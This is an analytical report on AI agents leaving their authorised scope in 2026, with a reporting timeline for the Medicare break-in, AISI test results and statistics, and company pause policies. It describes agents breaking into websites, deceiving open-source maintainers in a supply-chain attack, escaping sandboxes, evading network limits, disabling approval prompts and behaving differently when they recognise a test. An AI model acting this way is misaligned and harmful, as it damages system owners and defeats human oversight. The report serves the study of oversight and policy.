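A file can also be reachable without being public. In Victoria, anyone who found the exposed key could query the health reporting system. OpenAI says it is unclear how accessible this information should have been, because that depends on the agency's policies. The crime map in New South Wales is harder to judge. The public tool gives browsers a credential to load the map, and the agent used the tool to request information about the system behind it. The server responded, but its owner probably didn't intend for visitors to collect operational logs.

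The economist's permissions can't settle such cases, because she can't consent on the website owner's behalf, just as Ana couldn't waive her airline's rule. Owners express their wishes through login pages, error messages and terms of use. Many also publish a file called robots.txt, which lists pages that automated programs should leave alone, but a program can ignore it. An agent would have to find, interpret and obey these rules, usually with no software enforcing them.

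It would help if an agent that was refused by a website looked for the information elsewhere or reported that it couldn't find it, instead of trying another way into the same site. If the agent had followed this rule in June, it would have stopped at the Medicare site's first block. But websites also return errors because of faults, mistyped addresses or heavy traffic. An agent needs to distinguish refusals from these other errors, because it would be of little use if it gave up at every error and would repeat the Medicare case if it tried to get round them all. Developers can train models to tell the difference, but then whether an agent stops when refused depends on the model's judgement.

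Checking actions one at a time also has a weakness, because each piece of the split token could pass a scanner that would have caught the complete token. OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI chose the cases and judged the failures itself, and the model didn't always attempt the same actions in the replays.

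### Lost answers and tired approvers

OpenAI has blocked live internet access in the research environments involved in the government cases and now gives models saved copies of web pages, which agents can't use to break into the websites themselves. This is OpenAI's most effective remedy for these cases, but it also restricts agents the most.

However, many statistics websites produce a table only when somebody requests it, so a saved copy contains only the tables already requested and may lack the one showing spending on skin medicines in each Victorian community. The agent would then have to report that it couldn't find the figure. That is acceptable in training, but a customer who pays for an agent to book travel or check a current price needs live websites.

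Human approval also takes time, and people review requests less carefully the more often they have to approve them, a problem called approval fatigue. If the economist's agent asked for approval 120 times a day and she spent 30 seconds on each request, she would lose an hour a day. After a month of harmless requests, she might spend only three seconds on each. That would save most of the hour, but she would probably miss a harmful request.

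Asking only about consequential steps reduces the problem. With six requests a day, she could give each one the full 30 seconds and spend only three minutes. But somebody has to decide in advance which steps are consequential. Most people would include payments, deletions and public posts, but few would include a query to a government statistics page, so the Medicare agent's decisive request might never have reached a person for approval.

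Individual approval is impossible in large-scale training. OpenAI's review of past activity covered billions of training and test runs, according to Information Age's timeline. If each of one billion runs needed a single 30-second approval, one person would need about 4,000 working years to approve them all. It is more realistic to involve people when monitoring detects a problem. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and called staff for an urgent review.

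Even for a single user, developers have to choose how often safeguards should interrupt work. OpenAI deliberately made its first safeguards for the long-running model conservative, and has since adjusted them to cut unnecessary interruptions. The agent must not be able to make that choice itself. In one of the low-severity cases, the model started a second coding session with approval prompts turned off, although its task didn't require this.

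### Eighty-eight days from break-in to shutdown

The Medicare website stayed online for almost three months after the break-in. Documents that the Australian government released on 23 November, at a senator's request, show what happened in that time:

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Days since the break-in | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent breaks in |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date |
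| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | 84 | Agency staff see the email |
| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirms the flaw, informs the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the website offline |
| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of the incident |
| 24 September | 97 | Albanese announces it |

Nobody knew about the break-in for most of this period. At the parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered it if the company had not emailed the agency. Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had not detected the break-in.

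OpenAI then took 29 days to tell the agency. Kwon said the company had wanted to learn more first, and conceded that it should have given notice much sooner, even with partial information. The delay did not produce a reliable account, since OpenAI still said in its email that there was no evidence of access to credentials. A company does have reason to avoid alarming people with a mistaken report, but an early notice marked as provisional would have been more useful to the agency.

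The form of the message also caused trouble. OpenAI sent it to an address for security tips from the public, and TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* says it began by notifying the agency of a "security vulnerability". That resembles the procedure in OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other organisations' software and prefers to report them through security email addresses and national response teams. The procedure suits a researcher who has only found a weakness, but OpenAI's model had also used it. After an intrusion, the system's owner has to find out what the intruder read, took or left behind, as well as repair the weakness.

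Services Australia was slow as well. Staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began to validate the report only after the weekend. They rated the incident "low" in impact and at first planned to tell the minister's office at a regular meeting. The Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI the day after hearing of the incident.

### Who should be told, and how soon

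The owner of the affected system should hear about an incident first, because only the owner can repair the system and check its records. The notice should also go to the national cybersecurity agency, which can find the right people if the owner's inbox is unattended. A body that studies AI risks needs the information less urgently, but it can spot patterns across incidents. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the Medicare case only after a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had contacted it.

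There should be a separate deadline for informing the public, because developers and system owners may both prefer silence. On 18 September the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A short delay can be justified, for example to give the owner time to repair a flaw that others could exploit. But without a time limit, the two organisations responsible for the failures could decide when anyone else found out.

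AI developers can clearly give notice within a few days. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that OpenAI told the New South Wales government about the fire-history case within 48 hours. Anthropic said at the hearing that it would inform Australian authorities within days, or sooner. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But those reports go to European authorities, so even a prompt one might not have reached Services Australia.

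If OpenAI had been required to notify the website's owner within 72 hours of discovering the break-in, the agency would have known by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. If OpenAI had also contacted the Signals Directorate, the agency might have taken the website offline within another day or two. The requirement could not have prevented the break-in, but it would have left less time for someone else to use the same flaw and given investigators fresher records.

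A duty that starts at discovery would have made no difference to the first 54 days, when OpenAI didn't know about the incident, and it can even give a developer a reason not to look. OpenAI says its wider search, which uses AI models to review about 50 petabytes of data, costs more than $500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025. A better rule would also require developers to check their agents' outside connections within a fixed time. Doing this while the agents were running would cost much less than searching old data later.

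The threshold for reporting is harder to set. Data-breach rules usually concern personal information, and according to OpenAI the Medicare case involved none. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that checks before release may not prevent every incident, so oversight after release matters more. But the Medicare model was never meant for release, so a reporting duty limited to products on sale would also have missed this case.

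A sensible threshold would be any access by a route that the owner had not offered to the public. This would include the Medicare and fire-history cases, and also the Census case, in which the data was public but the agent had no right to use the credentials. Ordinary visits to public pages would not count, because owners notified of every such visit might overlook the serious notices. Developers would still have to judge difficult cases like the crime map, and should report them if in doubt, since the owner knows best what visitors may see.

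OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting. The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and a taskforce is examining gaps in the reporting rules and whether the access broke Australian law. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that incident reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had not met that standard. The legislation could set a deadline and name a recipient, but complete reports also depend on how well developers record and review what their agents do.

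## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of whether models stay within scope

Break-ins like the one at Medicare show that agents can leave their scope, but give little indication of how often they do, because usually nobody knows how many comparable runs went as planned. A test with a known number of runs can measure the rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, produced such figures twice in 2026, first from a test on the live internet that went wrong in July and then from a simulation it built afterwards.

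AISI had already been counting smaller violations in its ordinary hacking tests. Its analysis of those tests, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July, defines cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action that a model takes as a shortcut to its goal. An AI monitor read the record of each run, including the model's reasoning, and flagged violations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models cheated, and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability. Asking the models afterwards was of little use, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

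One of those attempts should have worried AISI more than it did. A configuration error had made a task impossible, and the model given that task ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. AISI strengthened its own systems, but four days after publishing the analysis, it began a test in which agents had open access to the internet.

### Nineteen actions on the live internet

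The July test compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. AISI tested seven models on them in 122 runs. The models had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a flag. They worked inside virtual machines with internet access, so they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

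In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI's prompt named the practice networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but didn't explain what they could do on the internet. AISI meant the agents to attack only the practice networks, so it judged their actions against that boundary. It counted two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol as unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside those networks and the task did not require them.

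This standard depends on what the tester intended, which the agents partly had to infer. An agent could reasonably conclude that it was allowed to visit GitHub to download a tool, but it is much harder to argue that it was allowed to deceive people there. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service, so the agents had crossed GitHub's boundary as the owner as well as the tester's.

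AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the number of runs for the two models involved, from which the rest of the table follows:

| Model | Runs | Runs with violations | Unsanctioned actions | Share of runs with violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 2.9% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 19 | 8.2% |

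Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a real open-source project, to which anyone can propose changes. This kind of attack, called a supply-chain attack, reaches its victims through software they trust. The agent invented people to vouch for its code, and when somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the change. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases this had depended on people's vigilance. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had not seen a clearer case of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to.

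GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were less serious. It used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, registered accounts with outside services and put attack code on a publicly accessible server. The server did not work as planned.

AISI discovered the unsanctioned activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, far faster than OpenAI had managed nine days earlier. But the activity had started on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring specifically for the test.

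AISI identifies several causes. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without leaving the intended scope. The error does not explain every case, because some agents crossed the boundary even when they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because that instruction had not seemed necessary with earlier models. It now plans to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default, add live monitoring, and check that tasks have a permitted solution.

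Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report, which describes the targets as "in practice, real people and organisations", but AISI's early analysis of what the agents understood about the targets was mixed. AISI designed the test, ran it and judged the results, so it intends to have METR review the incident. Anthropic also said it would assess the Mythos 5 transcripts.

### The arithmetic of clean runs

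Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, but chance affects a count this small. Wilson's method, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. If somebody repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The calculation assumes that the runs were independent, meaning that the result of one did not change the odds in another.

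The combined rate of 8.2% also depends on how many times AISI happened to run each model. It isn't a good estimate for either Mythos 5, whose interval is 11.4% to 35.2%, or GPT-5.6 Sol, whose interval is 0.5% to 14.5%.

For a model with no violations, the question is how high its true rate could still be. Let *p* be the chance of a violation in one run. The chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

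(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean, independent runs | Highest violation rate they leave open |
|---|---|
| 44 | 6.8% |
| 122 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Even if all 122 runs had been clean, the true violation rate could still have been 2.5%, or one in 40 runs. The five models without violations had only 44 runs in total, or around nine each if AISI divided them about evenly. A model with nine clean runs could still have a violation rate of up to 28%, which is higher than the 20.9% observed for Mythos 5. The clean record of any one of these models is therefore very weak evidence that it is safer than Mythos 5.

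Missed violations weaken the bound further. AISI treats the rates in its cheating analysis as lower estimates because its monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor caught only 80% of violations, a developer would need about 37,500 runs without an alarm, instead of 30,000, to support a bound of 1 violation in 10,000 runs.

For long tasks, this many runs would be very expensive. In a harder AISI test from December, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that rate, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million and take nearly 53 years if run one after another. Large developers could afford this and run many tests at once, but probably not for every version of every model.

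### Runs that were not independent

The July runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used this material. GPT-5.6 Sol's only run with violations involved another agent's token, so it might have had no violations without the earlier activity.

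The ten bad runs are therefore closer to one event that led to several others than to ten separate events. A repeat of the test might produce none, or many more than ten if an agent left better instructions. The interval of 4.5% to 14.4% assumes that the runs were independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Sealing each run off from the others would stop agents from sharing notes, but it would not make the runs independent. Copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, and an error in a prompt affects every run that uses it. Suppose a developer carries out 30,000 clean runs by repeating 300 tasks 100 times each. If the model always behaves the same way on a given task, the developer has only 300 independent observations, and the bound is 1% rather than 0.01%.

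Repeated runs of the same task fall between identical and independent. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number in each group and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 100 repeats and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9. The 30,000 runs are then worth about 2,750 independent ones, which gives a bound of roughly 1 in 900. The correction is only approximate for events this rare, but it shows that a developer learns more from testing new tasks than from repeating old ones.

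The same dependence affects agents in use. A low average rate of violations could mean occasional isolated violations, or long periods without any and then an attack involving hundreds of agents, as at Hugging Face. The average would offer little reassurance to the owner of a server targeted in such an attack.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated internet

AISI next built a test based on attacks like the one in July, but this time nobody outside could be harmed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, the agent faces a difficult hacking challenge in which the internet seems to be switched on by accident. The agent has no real connection, and other AI models write the responses to everything it tries. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. The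 classifiers were off again.

AISI published its results on 28 September, the day before the companies signed the Accord. GPT-5.5 never carried a supply-chain attack on an out-of-scope target through to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These rates reflect both willingness and skill, because they exclude failed attempts. However, AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general more often than the older models, so greater skill probably isn't the only reason for its higher rate.

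OpenAI's system card gives a different figure for Astra, which attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was in scope. The count fell to 2 of 500 when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly. The 12.0% and the 29.2% may come from different sets of scenarios, so averaging them would be a mistake.

The stricter wording had a clearer effect, reducing violations by a factor of about 30, much as a written scope had helped Claude Code avoid unrequested actions. But attacks still occurred in 2 of 500 runs, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.4%.

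Astra often asked permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. According to OpenAI's card, Astra tried to ask in 81% of cases and went ahead in 27% despite receiving only automated messages. The reply was vague, and a person might also have read it as permission to decide, but even a clear "yes" would not have made an attack acceptable, because no user could have authorised an attack on somebody else's software.

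In OpenAI's own tests, Astra stayed within scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. For one test, OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second flag in a nearby system that the model wasn't supposed to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on these nearby systems in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. In another test, after a second AI model refused an action as unsafe, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. When a workplace program showed a warning or an access error, Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

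Both sets of results can be correct. Astra seems better than Sol at respecting a refusal or leaving test infrastructure alone, but worse when a supply-chain attack would let it complete an apparently hopeless task. OpenAI notes that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions across other tasks, although it built no training exercises to imitate the planted-flag test. Either the company's own results or AISI's alone would give customers an incomplete picture of where the model stays within limits.

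### Differences between testing and everyday use

The most obvious difference from customer use is that AISI switches off the classifiers to find out the most a model can do. It acknowledges that OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this kind of attack. In OpenAI's earlier experiments, the software and instructions of its coding product also made such attacks much rarer. The 29.2% figure is therefore not an estimate of what a paying customer's agent will do.

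However, developers also run models without some of these protections, as OpenAI did in both the Hugging Face and Medicare cases. AISI concludes from the events of July that agents used in internal research, as well as agents on sale, may cause harm. Its tests are a better guide to how models behave in a developer's own research environments than in ordinary use.

The measured rate also depends on the choice of task. AISI gave Astra a difficult challenge, a record of failure and an apparently open route to the internet. Its 8.2% figure is therefore a rate for situations that tempt a model to exceed its scope, and most work isn't like that. Anthropic's wider scan of its own records found a far lower rate, with four incidents in 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1 in 2.3 million. Neither figure is wrong, but they describe very different mixtures of work.

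OpenAI tried to test Astra under more everyday conditions by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra wrote a new final turn for each task, and other software simulated the results of its actions. A monitor raised serious flags for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 of these flags (0.063%), and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. In one flagged case, which did not involve a deliberately impossible task, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages.

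The replay can't give a reliable rate of unintended access for customers because it covered only the last turn of each task, OpenAI's own monitor judged the results, and the serious flags included other faults, such as deleting data. The number of violations also depends on how much customers use the agents. If customers gave agents 10 million tasks a day, the same rate would produce about 6,300 serious flags. A developer could halve the rate and still have more violations than before if use tripled.

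A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In an experiment AISI published in April, an open-source agent inside a sandbox identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, treat a model's ability to recognise a test as something to measure alongside its behaviour, since it affects how much that behaviour can reveal.

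If a model suspects it is being tested, that can distort the results in either direction. For example, the model may behave better than usual. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its short testing period were not substantial evidence that the model was well aligned.

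In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws. If it attacked only targets that it knew to be fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. But such a model is safe only if it never mistakes a real system for a fake, and Mythos 5 had made this mistake in Anthropic's tests. Suppose a model attacks 30% of the time when it believes everything is simulated, and never otherwise. If it wrongly believed this in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks, it would attack a real system in 3 of every 10,000 real tasks. When OpenAI published the card, AISI was still investigating how much Astra's beliefs influenced its actions.

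### Claims that a test can refute

A single confirmed violation disproves a claim that a model never leaves its scope, even if the tester chose an unusually tempting task, because the claim covers all tasks. OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, which led the company to withhold that model, could disprove such a claim without estimating how often customers would see a violation.

However many test runs a model completes without going out of scope, they can't show that it never will. They can only support an upper limit on how often it does, and only for tasks and safeguards like those in the test. OpenAI likewise warns in its card that Astra's zero rate on the planted flags doesn't show that the model would respect every boundary in real settings.

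Showing that a model can carry out an attack is much easier than showing that it will stay within scope. In AISI's December test, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had to take control of a well-defended simulated company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 independent runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 78%. In a test of scope, 12 runs without a violation would still be consistent with a violation rate of up to 22%.

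In the December test, AISI told the models to attack the network and cut off internet access, so the test did not measure whether they would stay within scope. The network had no human defenders, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The result is still relevant to the pledge because, if newer models can get through stronger defences, each violation may do more damage, even if violations become no more common.

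Neither of AISI's scope tests can show a breach of the Accord, because the companies had not yet signed it. The significance of similar results now would depend on how one reads the access clause. If it strictly promises an outcome, one real intrusion like the attempt in July would be a breach, provided the clause covers testing by outsiders. A simulated attack would not itself be a breach, because the model would not have reached anyone's system, but it would be a reason to doubt that the company could keep its promise.

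Under the looser reading, the companies promised only robust controls. A developer could then fairly object that AISI had removed some of those controls before the test. Repeating the simulation with the product's safeguards on would address this objection, and the difference between the two rates would show how much the safeguards contribute. A good result would still be little evidence of how models behave in internal research, where some safeguards may be off.

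A company that wanted outsiders to check its promise would have to specify the kind of task, the safeguards in place and the highest violation rate it considers acceptable. For example, it might promise that its agent will access systems outside its scope in fewer than 1 in 1,000 coding tasks with standard safeguards on. About 3,000 independent runs without a violation would support that claim, and a few dozen violations in the same number of runs would refute it. An outside auditor could carry out that many runs.

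## Training pauses and a withheld model: how companies enforce their own rules

The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set out how each company decides whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. These decisions depend mainly on what the model is able to do, and much less on whether it follows instructions. None of the policies sets a limit on how often an agent may leave its scope, such as fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, that an outside auditor could check.

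### Rules based on ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm: making biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified the safeguards for a Critical model.

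OpenAI's framework has no separate threshold for a model acting outside its authorised scope. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as research categories, which the company studies but does not yet track the way it tracks hacking. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that only the hacking category triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model that constantly ignored its instructions but was poor at hacking might therefore not trigger them.

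OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, comes a little closer to covering a pre-release test like ExploitGym. It applies to released models and, in some cases, to models in internal use that might get round human oversight. But as with the Accord, it is debatable whether such a test counts as internal use.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, also starts from levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm. It merges misalignment and the automation of AI research into one risk area, according to a review titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since 8 July, consists largely of recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals and a series of risk reports, and provides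 for outside review.

The companies wrote these policies to prevent catastrophes, so the policies reasonably do not cover an agent that sends an unwanted email. The Accord's access clause, however, has no minimum level of harm, so a company could follow its own policy and still break the promise it made in September.

### Who can change the rules

Each company can rewrite its own policy. At OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The review of Google's framework calls the new governance section thin and says the framework relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

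Anthropic has made the most consequential change. In its first policy, from September 2023, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of ability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Under an appendix on competitors, it would now not have to pause if it lacked a significant lead.

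In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic makes a serious argument that if a careful developer stops while its rivals continue, the least careful companies may set the pace, and the world may be no safer.

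According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders considered this a broken promise, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. The second conclusion goes too far, but Anthropic is now free to continue when rivals are close, which is mainly when a promise to pause is useful. A company with a long lead loses little by waiting.

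OpenAI has kept a similar exception. If a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and having to announce it makes the exception harder to abuse.

Policies also change often. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months. Frequent revision makes sense in a field that moves this fast, but anyone checking whether the company kept its commitments has to find out which version applied at the time.

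### What OpenAI stopped in August and September

OpenAI made three decisions in the summer and autumn of 2026 that cost it time or sales:

| | August pause | September pause | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face attack and early signs of Astra's hacking ability | An agent in training reached a public chatbot | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |
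| What stopped | Some training for two weeks, and the largest planned run for longer | Training, tests and tool use with the most capable models | A public release planned for October |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and tests | Work with less capable models | Sales of GPT-6 Astra and releases of other models |
| Condition for resuming | Stronger isolation and monitoring, and more evidence of alignment | Proof that the gap was closed, and further attacks on OpenAI's own defences | The published framework has no pass mark for staying in scope |
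| Outcome | The largest run started on 28 August | Training resumed on 1 October | OpenAI had not released it by mid-November |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the August measures. Right after the attack on Hugging Face came to light, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided whether each kind of work could restart safely.

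On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In RL, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

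The two-week pause covered only models intended for release, even though most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had run on a research prototype that was never meant for release. The earlier stop on research computers and the hold on the largest run partly made up for this gap.

OpenAI now requires network controls that still hold if an agent takes over one program or supporting service. It also extended monitoring to all RL training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough AI reviewers. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, says in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that teams whose work did not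 meet the new standards had to wait until it did.

One of the new rules was first tested publicly on 20 September. An agent in a training run had to identify a blogger from a set of clues. It was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, but its searches there found nothing useful. It guessed which public test the question came from and looked there for the answer, but didn't find it. Then it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that, once this worked, the agent sent 18 more questions, four of which asked for ways to get wider access to the internet.

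Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether to stop it themselves. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, although OpenAI's new rule allowed only 30 minutes.

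OpenAI then paused all other training, tests and tool use with its most capable models. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the scoring system had already correctly penalised the behaviour. The agent had apparently only questioned a chatbot, yet the response was much stricter than in June, when staff let a test continue after an alert.

During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents used previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it repaired these weaknesses and found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are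 difficult to exploit or that the monitors would detect.

The pause lasted 11 days counting from the incident, but OpenAI decided on the wider stop afterwards, so most of the affected work may have halted for less time. On 23 October, OpenAI disclosed that training had resumed 22 days earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the day before this disclosure, METR and Redwood Research published several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

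### Anthropic's halt and the withheld Astra

Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations in July to search for breaches. It also paused reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. An environment is a practice setting in which a model trains, such as a simulated office network. The pause did not cover all of Anthropic's training. By late November the company was again publishing tests of how its models behave in weakened sandboxes, with Siren.

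Anthropic's halt came five months after it dropped its pledge to pause, which supports its claim that it can act responsibly without a fixed rule. But stopping some environments for a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a whole model while competitors release theirs, so the halt is little evidence of whether Anthropic would have made the sacrifice its old policy required.

OpenAI withheld an entire model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, names it as a model the company held back. OpenAI went ahead with other models in the same series. Its *Safety* page lists a safety report for GPT-6.1 Terra, published on 26 October, and includes GPT-6.1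 Sol among the latest models. By December, AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

This is the best evidence that a company will act on a scope problem before it harms customers. The tests were internal, and OpenAI gave up a release planned for the following month. But it had started selling GPT-6 Astra weeks earlier, and AISI found that a pre-release version of that model attacked out-of-scope targets in simulation when its safeguards were off. Without results for both models on the same tests, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was unusually strict with the newer model or too lenient with the older one.

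### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). It puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. Nuclear power and aviation have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to AI and says a developer should be able to explain why it considers a system safe enough to develop as well as to release.

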